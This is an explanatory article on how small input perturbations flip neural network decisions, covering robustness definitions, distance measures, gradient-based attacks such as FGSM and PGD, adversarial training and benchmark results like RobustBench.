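# Robustness and stability of neural network decisions under small input perturbations

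## Scores, decisions and small changes to an input

A neural network is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns another. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts using many examples. Networks sort photographs, steer machines and write text, and most of these uses require a definite answer, such as whether a sign is a stop sign, whether a car should brake, or which word comes next. A network is robust, or stable, if its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Small changes often do alter the answer, however. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes how a network that correctly labels a photograph as a panda can give a different label to a copy that looks the same to a person. The problem also affects systems that apply human-written rules to a network's answers.

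### From numbers to a decision

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of brightness values. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. The network passes the 784 numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and puts each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer outputs one score for each possible answer, so ten scores for the ten digits. Scores that have not been converted into probabilities are called logits.

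A separate, simple step turns scores into a decision. It usually picks the answer with the highest score. When there are only two possible answers, a single score and a threshold are enough. The malware detectors attacked in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, reposted in 2017) label a file legitimate if its score is below zero and malicious otherwise. A controller can apply the brakes whenever a score passes a set value. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The software around it then takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

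In a standard image classifier, the scores change continuously, so a small enough change in the pixels produces only a small change in the scores, but the decision can change abruptly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, locates this abrupt change at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two decisions tie. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has such a boundary, and right next to it an arbitrarily small change in the input is enough to change the answer. No training method can remove this sensitivity, but training can influence where the boundary runs and how far it lies from the inputs the system will encounter.

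### A classifier with two inputs

A toy example shows all of this with arithmetic. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers from a picture of a traffic light: *r*, the brightness of the red lamp, and *g*, the brightness of the green lamp, both between 0 and 1. It computes

red score = 3*r* + 0.5

green score = 4*g*

and the higher score wins. The decision boundary is the straight line on which 3*r* + 0.5 = 4*g*. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

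| *r* | *g* | Red score | Green score | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.04 | red |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 0.03 | green |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 0.03 | red |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.20 | 0.40 | 2.80 | red |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 1.10 | red |

Between the top two rows, each input number changes by 0.01 and neither score changes by more than 0.04, yet the decision changes from red to green. A change of decision between an input and its altered version is called a flip. Between the bottom two rows, the red score falls by 0.90 and the green score rises by 0.80, but the decision stays the same because the two scores started far apart. To tell whether a change in the scores will flip the decision, one therefore needs to know the starting margin as well as the size of the change.

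The direction of a change also matters. The third row also differs from the first by 0.01 in each number, but both numbers went up, the two scores rose by almost the same amount, and the decision stayed red. Of the four ways to move both numbers by exactly 0.01 from the first row, only one (red down, green up) flips the decision. Someone who chose each direction by tossing a coin would find it a quarter of the time, while someone who knew the weights would find it every time.

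*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers, which have straight boundaries, are also vulnerable to small input changes. The problem can therefore occur without the far more tangled boundaries of real networks.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is a change made to an input, and we need a way to measure its size before we can call it small. Two distances are most common for images. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel.

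Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of √(784 × 0.01²) = 0.28. Brightening a single pixel by 0.28 gives the same ℓ2 distance but an ℓ∞ distance of 0.28. A faint haze over the whole picture and one visible speck can therefore be equally large in ℓ2 and differ by a factor of 28 in ℓ∞. Distances for pictures of different sizes are not directly comparable either. A common limit in current work is 4/255 in ℓ∞, about 0.016, which lets each colour value move by four of its 256 levels. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, with three values per pixel, a perturbation that uses this limit everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

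A distance and a limit ε define a perturbation set, which contains every version of an input whose changes count as small. Roughly speaking, a decision is ε-robust at an input if it is the same for everything within distance ε. The set need not be a plain ball around the input. In the malware study, the inputs were counts of keywords in PDF files. Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions, up to a maximum number, because adding a keyword to a PDF is easy and deleting one tends to corrupt the file.

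Pixel distances can also be large for changes that people would regard as trivial. If a camera turns slightly and the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the brightness can jump from 0 to 1 along every sharp edge between black and white. The ℓ∞ distance is then as large as it can be, though a viewer notices nothing. Snow and changes of lighting raise a similar difficulty, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for describing them with a separate model of natural variation, since no limit on pixel distance captures them.

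Text needs a different measure of small changes. A pixel can change imperceptibly, but *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that every change to a text is perceptible, and that words are discrete, with nothing halfway between "film" and "films". Texts also vary in length, so they cannot always be subtracted from one another position by position. The usual substitute is the Levenshtein or edit distance, which Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define as the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The distance from "film" to "films" is 1. In an example from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, that one-letter change flipped the decision of a language model trained to classify film reviews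 as positive or negative.

Edit distance does not track meaning. "The drug is now safe" and "the drug is not safe" differ by one letter, but a good system should change its answer between them. A careful paraphrase may share few words with the original. Morris and colleagues therefore propose judging a change to a text by whether it keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar, stays close in spelling and avoids looking suspicious to a reader, with the mix of criteria depending on the use. When they tightened the conditions on meaning and grammar for one well-known synonym-substitution attack, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the apparent instability had come from changes that human judges did not accept as small.

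A model's representation of a text does not reliably change more when the meaning changes than when only the wording does. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, compared edits that preserve a text's meaning with edits that alter it, and measured how far each moved the text's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. The edits that altered meaning moved the embedding further in 98–100% of cases for long paragraphs, but in only 20–30% for short queries built to be difficult.

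### The discovery in 2013

Two groups independently found the phenomenon in neural networks in 2013. Biggio and colleagues came to it from computer security, where earlier work had shown how to evade linear filters and a few related types. Their method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, meaning that one can calculate how the score responds to a slight change in each input number. The attacker starts with a malicious file, changes it in small steps that lower the score, and stops at the permitted distance from the original. Against linear detectors, 5 to 10 added keywords were nearly always enough to evade detection.

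In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 length that would make an image classifier assign a wrong label of their choosing, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every network and picture they tried, they found one that was hard to see. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every photograph "ostrich" after the researchers added a faint pattern to each. They named such inputs adversarial examples. To their surprise, the same altered picture often fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data, so the errors could not be due to chance features of one training run.

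Small changes to an input can still mislead recent models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models all describe a slightly altered picture of a panda as a dog.

### Random, accidental and chosen changes

How alarming this is depends on the source of the perturbation. Random noise, such as the grain in a dim photograph, pushes each input number up or down independently of the network. Accidental variation comes from events such as a moved camera or a typing error, and nobody selects it for its effect on the decision. A chosen perturbation is found by searching for the change that does the most harm. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the malicious use of such changes on a deployed system an evasion attack.

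Perturbations chosen to cause errors lower accuracy far more than random noise does. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with chosen perturbations whose typical size was 0.063 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times as strong, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. Current models that answer questions about images show the same pattern. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested one such model, LVR, keeping every colour value within 4/255 of the original. It answered 72% of questions correctly on the untouched images, 64% under random perturbations, and 0.33% under perturbations chosen with full access to the model.

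Accidental changes, which require no attacker, fall in between. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss imitated a slight turn of the camera by shifting the picture one pixel, removing a column of pixels on one side and adding a new one on the other. For DINOv2, then a state-of-the-art image model, a random shift changed the label 2.4% of the time, and at least one of the possible shifts changed it for 6.6% of the pictures. The internal representation was far less stable than the label. For close to 40% of the pictures, some one-pixel shift altered it so much that a different image became the closest match in a collection of 1,300. The representation can therefore change considerably even when the label stays the same, which matters if another component uses the representation.

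Deliberately chosen perturbations matter outside security too. Brau and colleagues observe that they are easy to compute and rarely occur by chance unless they are fairly large, but that the worst case is worth knowing whether or not anyone intends it. A spam filter will face its worst case because people are paid to find it, while for a sensor in a sealed machine the average case may be more useful to know.

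### Rules and hybrid systems

An explicit rule, such as "if the light is red, brake", is a statement that a person can read and a computer can apply exactly. It has no weights and always yields the same action given the same facts, which makes rules attractive as a remedy for the erratic behaviour of networks. But a camera supplies only pixel values, and in practice a network determines from them whether the light is red before the rule can be applied.

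A hybrid system is one whose final output depends on both learned networks and explicit rules. If the toy classifier above supplies the colour, lamp brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.49 give "red" and the car brakes. Brightnesses of 0.49 and 0.50 give "green", so the rule's condition is false and it does not trigger the brakes. The computer applies the rule correctly both times, but changing each brightness by 0.01 changes whether the car slows down.

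Rules can also act as an output filter that checks, corrects or replaces what the network proposes. Koomullil describes a system in which a language model proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and a small program with machine-checked rules decides whether it goes ahead. The checks are exact. Where they rely on a learned component's output, such as a judgment that two sentences mean the same thing, Koomullil lists that output as an assumption, and the guarantee holds only if it is correct.

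## What it means for a decision to be stable

A precise statement that a decision is stable has to name an input, a way of measuring distance and a limit ε. Write *f*(*x*) for the decision on an input *x*. In the definition that Brau and colleagues use, *f* is ε-robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within distance ε of *x*.

A single exception breaks the condition, however unlikely it is to turn up by chance.

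For the toy traffic-light classifier, with scores 3*r* + 0.5 for red and 4*g* for green, the largest such ε is the margin between the scores divided by 7, because changing each brightness by at most ε can lower the red score by 3ε and raise the green score by 4ε. At red and green brightnesses of 0.50 and 0.49, the margin is 0.04, so the decision stays red for any change smaller than 0.04/7, or about 0.0057. At 0.90 and 0.10, the margin is 2.80, so the decision stays red for any change smaller than 0.4.

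Some definitions leave ε out. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) call a classification robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, however small. Both inputs above meet this definition, since each is at least a small distance from the decision boundary. The definition suits a logic of robust classification, but an engineer who knows how noisy the camera is needs to know the size of the neighbourhood.

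Robustness at one input does not guarantee robustness at its neighbours. If red brightness falls from 0.90 to 0.55 and green rises from 0.10 to 0.45, the decision is still red, but a further change of 0.05 in each produces a tie. A deployed system receives only the altered input, so it can examine only the region around that one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) raises the related question of whether, when two neighbouring inputs get different decisions, the original could be the "adversarial" one relative to its neighbour. Distance is the same in both directions, so neither input is ε-robust. To call one of them the corrupted version, we need to know which came first or which decision is right.

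Robust accuracy is the share of a task's inputs on which the decision is both correct and ε-robust. Suppose the five rows of the traffic-light table are a test set and the light is really red in all of them. The classifier gets four right, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.005, 40% at 0.01, and 20% at 0.2, where only the input at 0.90 and 0.10 still counts. Real classifiers also lose accuracy when their inputs are perturbed. The best model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) correctly classified 93.68% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Under a standard battery of attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, it classified 73.71% correctly.

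### Scores can be Lipschitz, decisions cannot

The other common way to express stability is to limit how much the scores can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant *L* if the distance between two outputs is never more than *L* times the distance between the two inputs. The toy classifier's scores have *L* = 4 when we measure both distances by the largest change in any one coordinate. According to Brau and colleagues, all networks built from standard feed-forward layers have Lipschitz scores, although the constant may be huge. The attention layers in most language models, however, have no such constant in general.

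A classifier's decisions have no finite Lipschitz constant. That is, no number *L* guarantees that the output changes by at most *L* times as much as the input. Suppose "red" is coded as 0 and "green" as 1, and two inputs lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If they are 0.001 apart, the output changes by 1,000 times as much as the input, and if they are a millionth apart, by a million times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the inputs get closer. In *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, Liu and Hansen (2025) state that a classifier that gives more than one answer on a connected set of inputs (one that does not fall into separate pieces) must be discontinuous somewhere. They set aside classifiers that depart from a constant answer only on a set of zero volume. A discontinuous function cannot be Lipschitz, so when people speak of a Lipschitz classifier, they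 mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

Deleting the inputs near the boundary can make the constant finite, but its value is arbitrary. For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers from −1 to 1, except those between −0.1 and 0.1, and we label the left part 0 and the right part 1. The label jumps by 1 across a gap of 0.2, so the constant is 5. If we label the right part 1,000 instead, the constant becomes 5,000 for the same task. Liu and Hansen add that the constant grows without limit as the gap narrows, and they expect the gap to narrow as one collects more data.

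The useful quantity is the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, from which one can compute a certificate. A small constant for the scores is not informative by itself because, as *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out, one can rescale the scores without changing any decision. Dividing both toy scores by 100 reduces *L* from 4 to 0.04, but it also shrinks the margins by the same factor and leaves the boundary where it was.

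### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

It would be convenient to have a classifier that was ε-robust at every possible input. A short argument rules this out.

1. The classifier gives different decisions to at least two inputs, say "3" to picture *a* and "8" to picture *b*.
2. A continuous path of permitted inputs joins *a* to *b*. For pictures, a gradual cross-fade from one to the other will do, since every pixel stays between 0 and 1 throughout.
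3. Cut the path into short steps. The decision is "3" at the start and something else at the end, so it must change across at least one step.
4. The two inputs at the ends of that step are neighbours with different decisions, so neither is robust at a distance of one step. The steps can be as short as we like. Hence no ε above zero works for all inputs.

In a cross-fade, no pixel changes by more than 1 in total. With 1,000 equal steps, some change of at most 0.001 per pixel flips the decision, and with a million steps, one of at most 0.000001 does. Bisection locates such a change by testing the midpoint of the path, keeping a half whose ends receive different decisions, and repeating. Twenty rounds shrink the interval to less than a millionth of the path.

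The first premise fails only for a classifier that always gives the same answer. The second fails if the permitted inputs fall into separate pieces, and strictly speaking they do in a computer, which stores each pixel at one of 256 levels. A weaker conclusion still holds. If two 784-pixel pictures get different decisions, one can be turned into the other in at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps, each shifting one pixel by one level, and the decision must change at one of those steps. Similarly, any text can be turned into any other by inserting and deleting characters, so every text classifier that gives more than one answer has some input for which a single-character edit changes the decision.

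The argument doesn't establish whether the fragile inputs matter. An image blended halfway between a 3 and an 8 is an odd input for a digit classifier, and its correct label may not be obvious.

### Restricting the condition

One option is to require robustness only at inputs that could plausibly occur. This works only if the classes are far enough apart. If a classifier is ε-robust at two inputs and gives them different decisions, they must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need two decisions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these distances in four image datasets and found that, except for a few faulty examples, images with different labels were more than 2ε apart for the usual values of ε. In SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the smallest separation after removing three of the 73,257 images was 0.094,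 about three times the ε of 0.031. A classifier can therefore be accurate and robust on all the remaining images, but this result doesn't show how to find one or how it would behave on other images.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) distinguishes global robustness, which covers every pair of nearby inputs, from run-time robustness, which covers only pairs among the inputs received so far. A globally robust classifier is always robust at run time, but a classifier that is robust at run time may still make different decisions on two nearby inputs it has not received.

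Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, respond by letting the classifier decline to answer. They add an output, written ⊥, for inputs too close to a boundary. Their global robustness condition is that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same decision unless at least one of them gets ⊥. The decision can then go from "3" to ⊥ to "8" on the path from *a* to *b*, with no short step directly from "3" to "8". In the toy classifier, answering "uncertain" whenever the margin is 0.07 or less keeps every input still classified as red more than 0.02 away from every input still classified as green. The input at 0.50 and 0.49 becomes uncertain, and the one at 0.60 and 0.30 stays red.

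A model that answered ⊥ to everything would satisfy the condition, so Leino and colleagues also count how often the model answers correctly. With an ℓ2 limit of 1.58, their model answered correctly on 63% of MNIST test digits. An arbitrarily small change can still move an input across the boundary between "green" and "uncertain". If a car brakes on "uncertain" but not on "green", such a change still decides whether it brakes, so the extra answer only moves the jump to a place where it may do less harm.

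*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead looks for the lowest confidence threshold above which no permitted perturbation changes the decision. If confidence is measured by the margin, that threshold is 0.07 for the toy classifier under changes of up to 0.01. A targeted version forbids only changes to one named class, which would suit a driver, for whom red misread as green is much worse than green misread as red. Because definitions vary so much, the phrase "globally robust" means little unless the definition is given. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition, and one of those it lists limits how far the output values may move without mentioning decisions.

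### Average distance to the boundary

Liu and Hansen keep every input in view but replace the yes-or-no condition with a quantity. For each input *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the distance to the nearest input that gets a different decision. Their class stability *S* adds up *h*(*x*) over the whole input region, as an integral:

*S*(*f*) = ∫ *h*(*x*) d*x*

They illustrate it with classifiers on the interval from −1 to 1, all of them discontinuous and so equally hopeless by the Lipschitz standard.

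| Classifier on [−1, 1] | Class stability |
|---|---|
| One class below 0, the other from 0 up | 1 |
| The same, with the boundary moved to −0.5 | 1.25 |
| Boundary at 0, with the wrong answer at exactly −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Boundary at 0, with the answers reversed at every irrational number | 0 |

The paper prints 0.5 for the third classifier, but the definition gives 0.375. The ranking matches intuition because the last classifier has inputs of both classes in every interval, however short, while the first has only one weak spot. Moving that spot towards the edge, where fewer inputs are near it, raises the total.

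An integral over the input region gives equal weight to every possible input, and nearly all possible images are meaningless static. Von Berg and colleagues therefore define class stability as the average of *h*(*x*) over inputs drawn from the data. An average can still hide fragile cases. Over the five traffic-light inputs, the average distance to the boundary is 0.114, yet a change of 0.006 is enough to flip the decision on three of them.

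Liu and Hansen use this measure to prove two theorems about what networks can represent. According to the first, for any target classifier on a bounded region and any ε above zero, some network agrees with the target at every point more than ε from the target's decision boundary. The network needs only one hidden layer if that layer can be as wide as necessary. It can instead be deep, with at most *d* + *q* + 2 units per layer, where *d* is the number of inputs and *q* is the number of classes. For MNIST, this limit is 796 units.

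The proof is constructive up to its last step. Each class has an ideal score equal to the input's distance from the boundary if that class is correct, and zero otherwise. These scores are continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A classical theorem guarantees that networks can approximate any continuous function on such a region to any desired accuracy, so there is a network whose scores are within ε/2 of the ideal ones. If ε = 0.1 and an input is 0.3 from the boundary, the network gives the correct class a score of at least 0.25 and every other class at most 0.05. Any change smaller than 0.2 therefore does not alter the network's decision, because the changed input is still more than 0.1 from the boundary.

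The second theorem, which concerns the total, states that there is a network whose class stability falls short of the target's by as little as one likes. The network agrees with the target on any chosen finite list of inputs that are not on the boundary, and disagrees with it only on a set of arbitrarily small volume. The theorem uses a modified distance that ignores exceptions with zero volume, and under that distance the first, third and fourth classifiers in the table all score 1. The volume condition is also weaker than it sounds. All the photographs anyone will ever take could fit into a tiny fraction of the space of possible pixel values, so a network could meet this condition and still be wrong on most of the photographs not on the list.

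Neither theorem shows that training will find such a network. Liu and Hansen leave open whether an algorithm can compute one, and they cite problems for which suitable networks provably exist but no algorithm can compute them beyond a certain accuracy. They also note that training usually does not reach the ideal scores, because its objective measures how well scores match the labels and has no term for the distance to the boundary. They estimated the class stability of four trained MNIST networks by attacking them. Under the same attack, the estimates for two networks with accuracies of 98.0% and 98.8% differed about fourfold.

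Models may be unstable partly because they are too small. Von Berg and colleagues prove that if a model fits *n* training examples better than the noise in their labels should allow, and has only about *n* parameters, it is very likely to be unstable. To fit the examples this well and be highly stable, a model needs on the order of *n* × *d* parameters, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, with 60,000 training pictures of 784 pixels each, that would be about 47 million parameters, though the relevant *d* may be far below 784 if digits vary in only a few ways. The result assumes that the data are spread out in a particular regular way, and it doesn't show that a model with enough parameters will be stable.

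### Stable, correct and provable

Stability and correctness are separate properties. If low sun shines on an unlit red lamp while a dirty green one glows faintly, the brightnesses might be 0.90 for red and 0.10 for green. The toy classifier then wrongly answers "red", and no change smaller than 0.4 will correct it. Brau and colleagues observe that guaranteeing correctness would require knowing the true answer when the system runs. Robust accuracy includes correctness, but only because someone has labelled the test set.

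A decision can also be stable even if no one can prove it. Heavy training on altered examples may produce a network that is very hard to fool but leave no way to compute a safe radius. For a linear classifier, by contrast, a simple formula gives the distance to the boundary, but that distance may be only 0.0057.

A further distinction concerns what the decision ought to be at the altered input. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) separates two requirements. Under "constant-in-the-ball" robustness, the classifier must give every input within ε the answer that is right for the original. Under "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, it must give each of those inputs the answer that is right for that input. The two coincide as long as no change within ε alters the truth. When one does, there are four possibilities to keep apart:

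| | Decision stays the same | Decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer stays the same** | stability worth having | harmful flip |
| **Right answer changes** | excessive insensitivity | a change that was needed |

The definition of ε-robustness depends only on the columns.

### When the right answer changes within ε

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes a failure in which the input's true class changes but the model's prediction does not, and reports that training against small perturbations makes this failure more common. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies a variant, reversing the usual search to look for large changes to an image that leave the model's prediction unchanged.

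In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took an MNIST digit, searched the training set for the closest picture of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as ε allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits, and a digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the automatic method changed 37% of digits and the hand edits changed 88%.

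Tramèr and colleagues tested these pictures on a network proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the automatically altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, in keeping with the proof, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it rests on the false premise that a change of 0.4 never turns one digit into another.

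An ε of 0.4 is extreme. At 0.5, every greyscale picture can be turned into the same uniform grey, so no two digits with different labels could both be robust. Problems also arise at smaller limits. When digits were altered within a limit of 0.3 so that people read them as different digits, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 never did. Even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

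Choosing ε more carefully helps only up to a point, because the size of a pixel change does not determine whether it changes what the image shows. In one photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the bird easily recognisable. A classifier robust to every change of that length would have to give the goldfinch and the pineapple the same label. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always ranks same-class inputs as closer than other inputs is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

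The same problem arises with colour photographs at the limits researchers commonly use. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best model got wrong under attack at ε = 8/255 and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, the model and most of the human viewers made the same wrong choice. The group estimates human accuracy on the full attacked set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify every picture the model did. With the invalid pictures removed, the model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three viewers from the same team are a small panel, but the result suggests that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target at this ε. It also makes the wide gaps between classes in existing datasets less reassuring, since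 those datasets don't include the altered pictures.

A related difficulty is that verifiers, programs that try either to prove a decision ε-robust or to produce a counterexample, can produce counterexamples that an expert might not consider errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show a 0 that a verifier altered until the network read it as a 6. The altered picture does look like a 6, so an expert might accept either reading, but the network has failed by the strict definition. They checked the counterexamples for one MNIST network by hand at a limit of 0.03, and their counts imply that 79 of 695, or 11%, were acceptable in this sense (the paper prints 12.86%). For one CIFAR-10 network, 35 of 615 were acceptable, or about 6%.

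One remedy is to give each input a set of allowed answers. A scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9 gets both labels, and the network fails only if some change within ε makes it answer something else, such as 8. Since experts cannot label thousands of pictures, a panel of nine other networks supplied the labels for MNIST. A label was allowed if at least three of them predicted it. When the verifier searched only for answers outside the allowed set, the share of acceptable counterexamples fell to 3.22%. But a hand check of the original counterexamples found that 44 of the 647 that the panel had classed as genuine errors were reasonable readings of the picture.

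## Measuring stability by attack and by sampling

Robust accuracy depends on whether a harmful change exists within distance ε of each test input. Testers cannot try every change to a 784-pixel image, so they either search for a harmful one or sample changes at random. Searching estimates the network's worst-case performance, and sampling estimates its average performance.

### Following the gradient

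Most searches try to raise the loss, ℓ, the number that training reduces. The loss is high when the correct answer *y* has a low score compared with the others. Its gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓℓ, lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input number by the full ε:

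*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*x*, *y*))

For a red light in the toy classifier, the loss rises when red brightness falls and green brightness rises, so the signs are −1 and +1. With ε = 0.01, the formula lowers red from 0.50 to 0.49 and raises green from 0.49 to 0.50, which flips the decision to green. Because the toy scores are linear, no other change within that limit raises the loss more.

In a real network the gradient varies with the input, and one long step can overshoot. Suppose that after a shift of *d* to the right, the correct answer leads its rival by 0.09 − 20*d* + 1000*d*². The lead shrinks at first, so the attack moves right. A single step of 0.02 brings the lead back to 0.09, but two steps of 0.005 reach *d* = 0.01, where the lead is −0.01 and the decision flips.

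Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of length α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The projection Π moves a point that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ limit, it clips every input value to within ε of the original and to the permitted range. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, uses 100 steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for 20 and 100 steps of size ε/10.

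If PGD flips a decision, the decision was not ε-robust, but if PGD fails, a better search might still succeed. The share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example in which a model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack. PGD left 29 correct, a variant that adjusts its step length automatically left 27, and combining that variant with a second one that uses a different loss left 26. The model was the same each time, so the lower figures are closer to its true robust accuracy on these images.

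The leaderboard's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients and some only its outputs. According to *RobustBench*, a large study with AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than almost all the original publications had reported. One model on the leaderboard had a published robust accuracy of 58%, which fell to 53.42% under AutoAttack.

### Searching for the smallest change

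PGD needs a value of ε in advance. A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest perturbation δ that makes the network wrong:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*, with *x* + δ a valid input

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that no formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes a deep network's decision, so solvers refine a perturbation step by step. One of their solvers shrinks the search radius after each successful attack and widens it after each failed one. The perturbation a solver returns may be larger than the true minimum but never smaller.

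After finding this length for every test input, one can plot robust accuracy against ε, where robust accuracy is the share of inputs whose shortest known harmful perturbation is longer than ε. The traffic-light classifier's robust accuracies of 60%, 40% and 20% at different limits are points on such a curve.

Two models' curves can cross, so the better model can depend on ε. Scionis and colleagues examined 20 defended models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they varied ε, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the AutoAttack ranking for ℓ2 perturbations. All 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places for ℓ∞.

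They also assembled combinations of attacks from a pool of seven solvers, within a budget of up to 12,000 passes through the network. They tested these combinations on 13 models not used to choose them and compared the results with the whole pool's best result. On 12 of the models for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞, the largest combination came at least as close to that best result as AutoAttack did. This comparison will not reveal a weak spot that all seven solvers miss.

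### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within each example's perturbation set:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ]

To estimate the inner maximum, the training program runs a PGD attack against the current weights for each batch of examples. It then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered pictures. Each adjustment changes which perturbations are harmful, so the program has to run the attack again on the next batch. With ten attack steps, every update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the finished network has no guarantee of robustness.

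The gain in robust accuracy is nonetheless large. These figures come from RobustBench's own tables, and all are for ℓ∞ perturbations:

| Data and limit | Model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarially trained, 2019 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
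| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | best listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 model is by Bartoldson and colleagues, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. The newest entry on the RobustBench leaderboard dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), so progress there has slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* gives a competing model, MeanSparse, a robust accuracy of 75.28%, which would put it first, but the RobustBench table lists it at 73.10%. RobustBench accepts outside evaluations that lower a model's score, so a stronger attack may explain the difference, though neither source states this.

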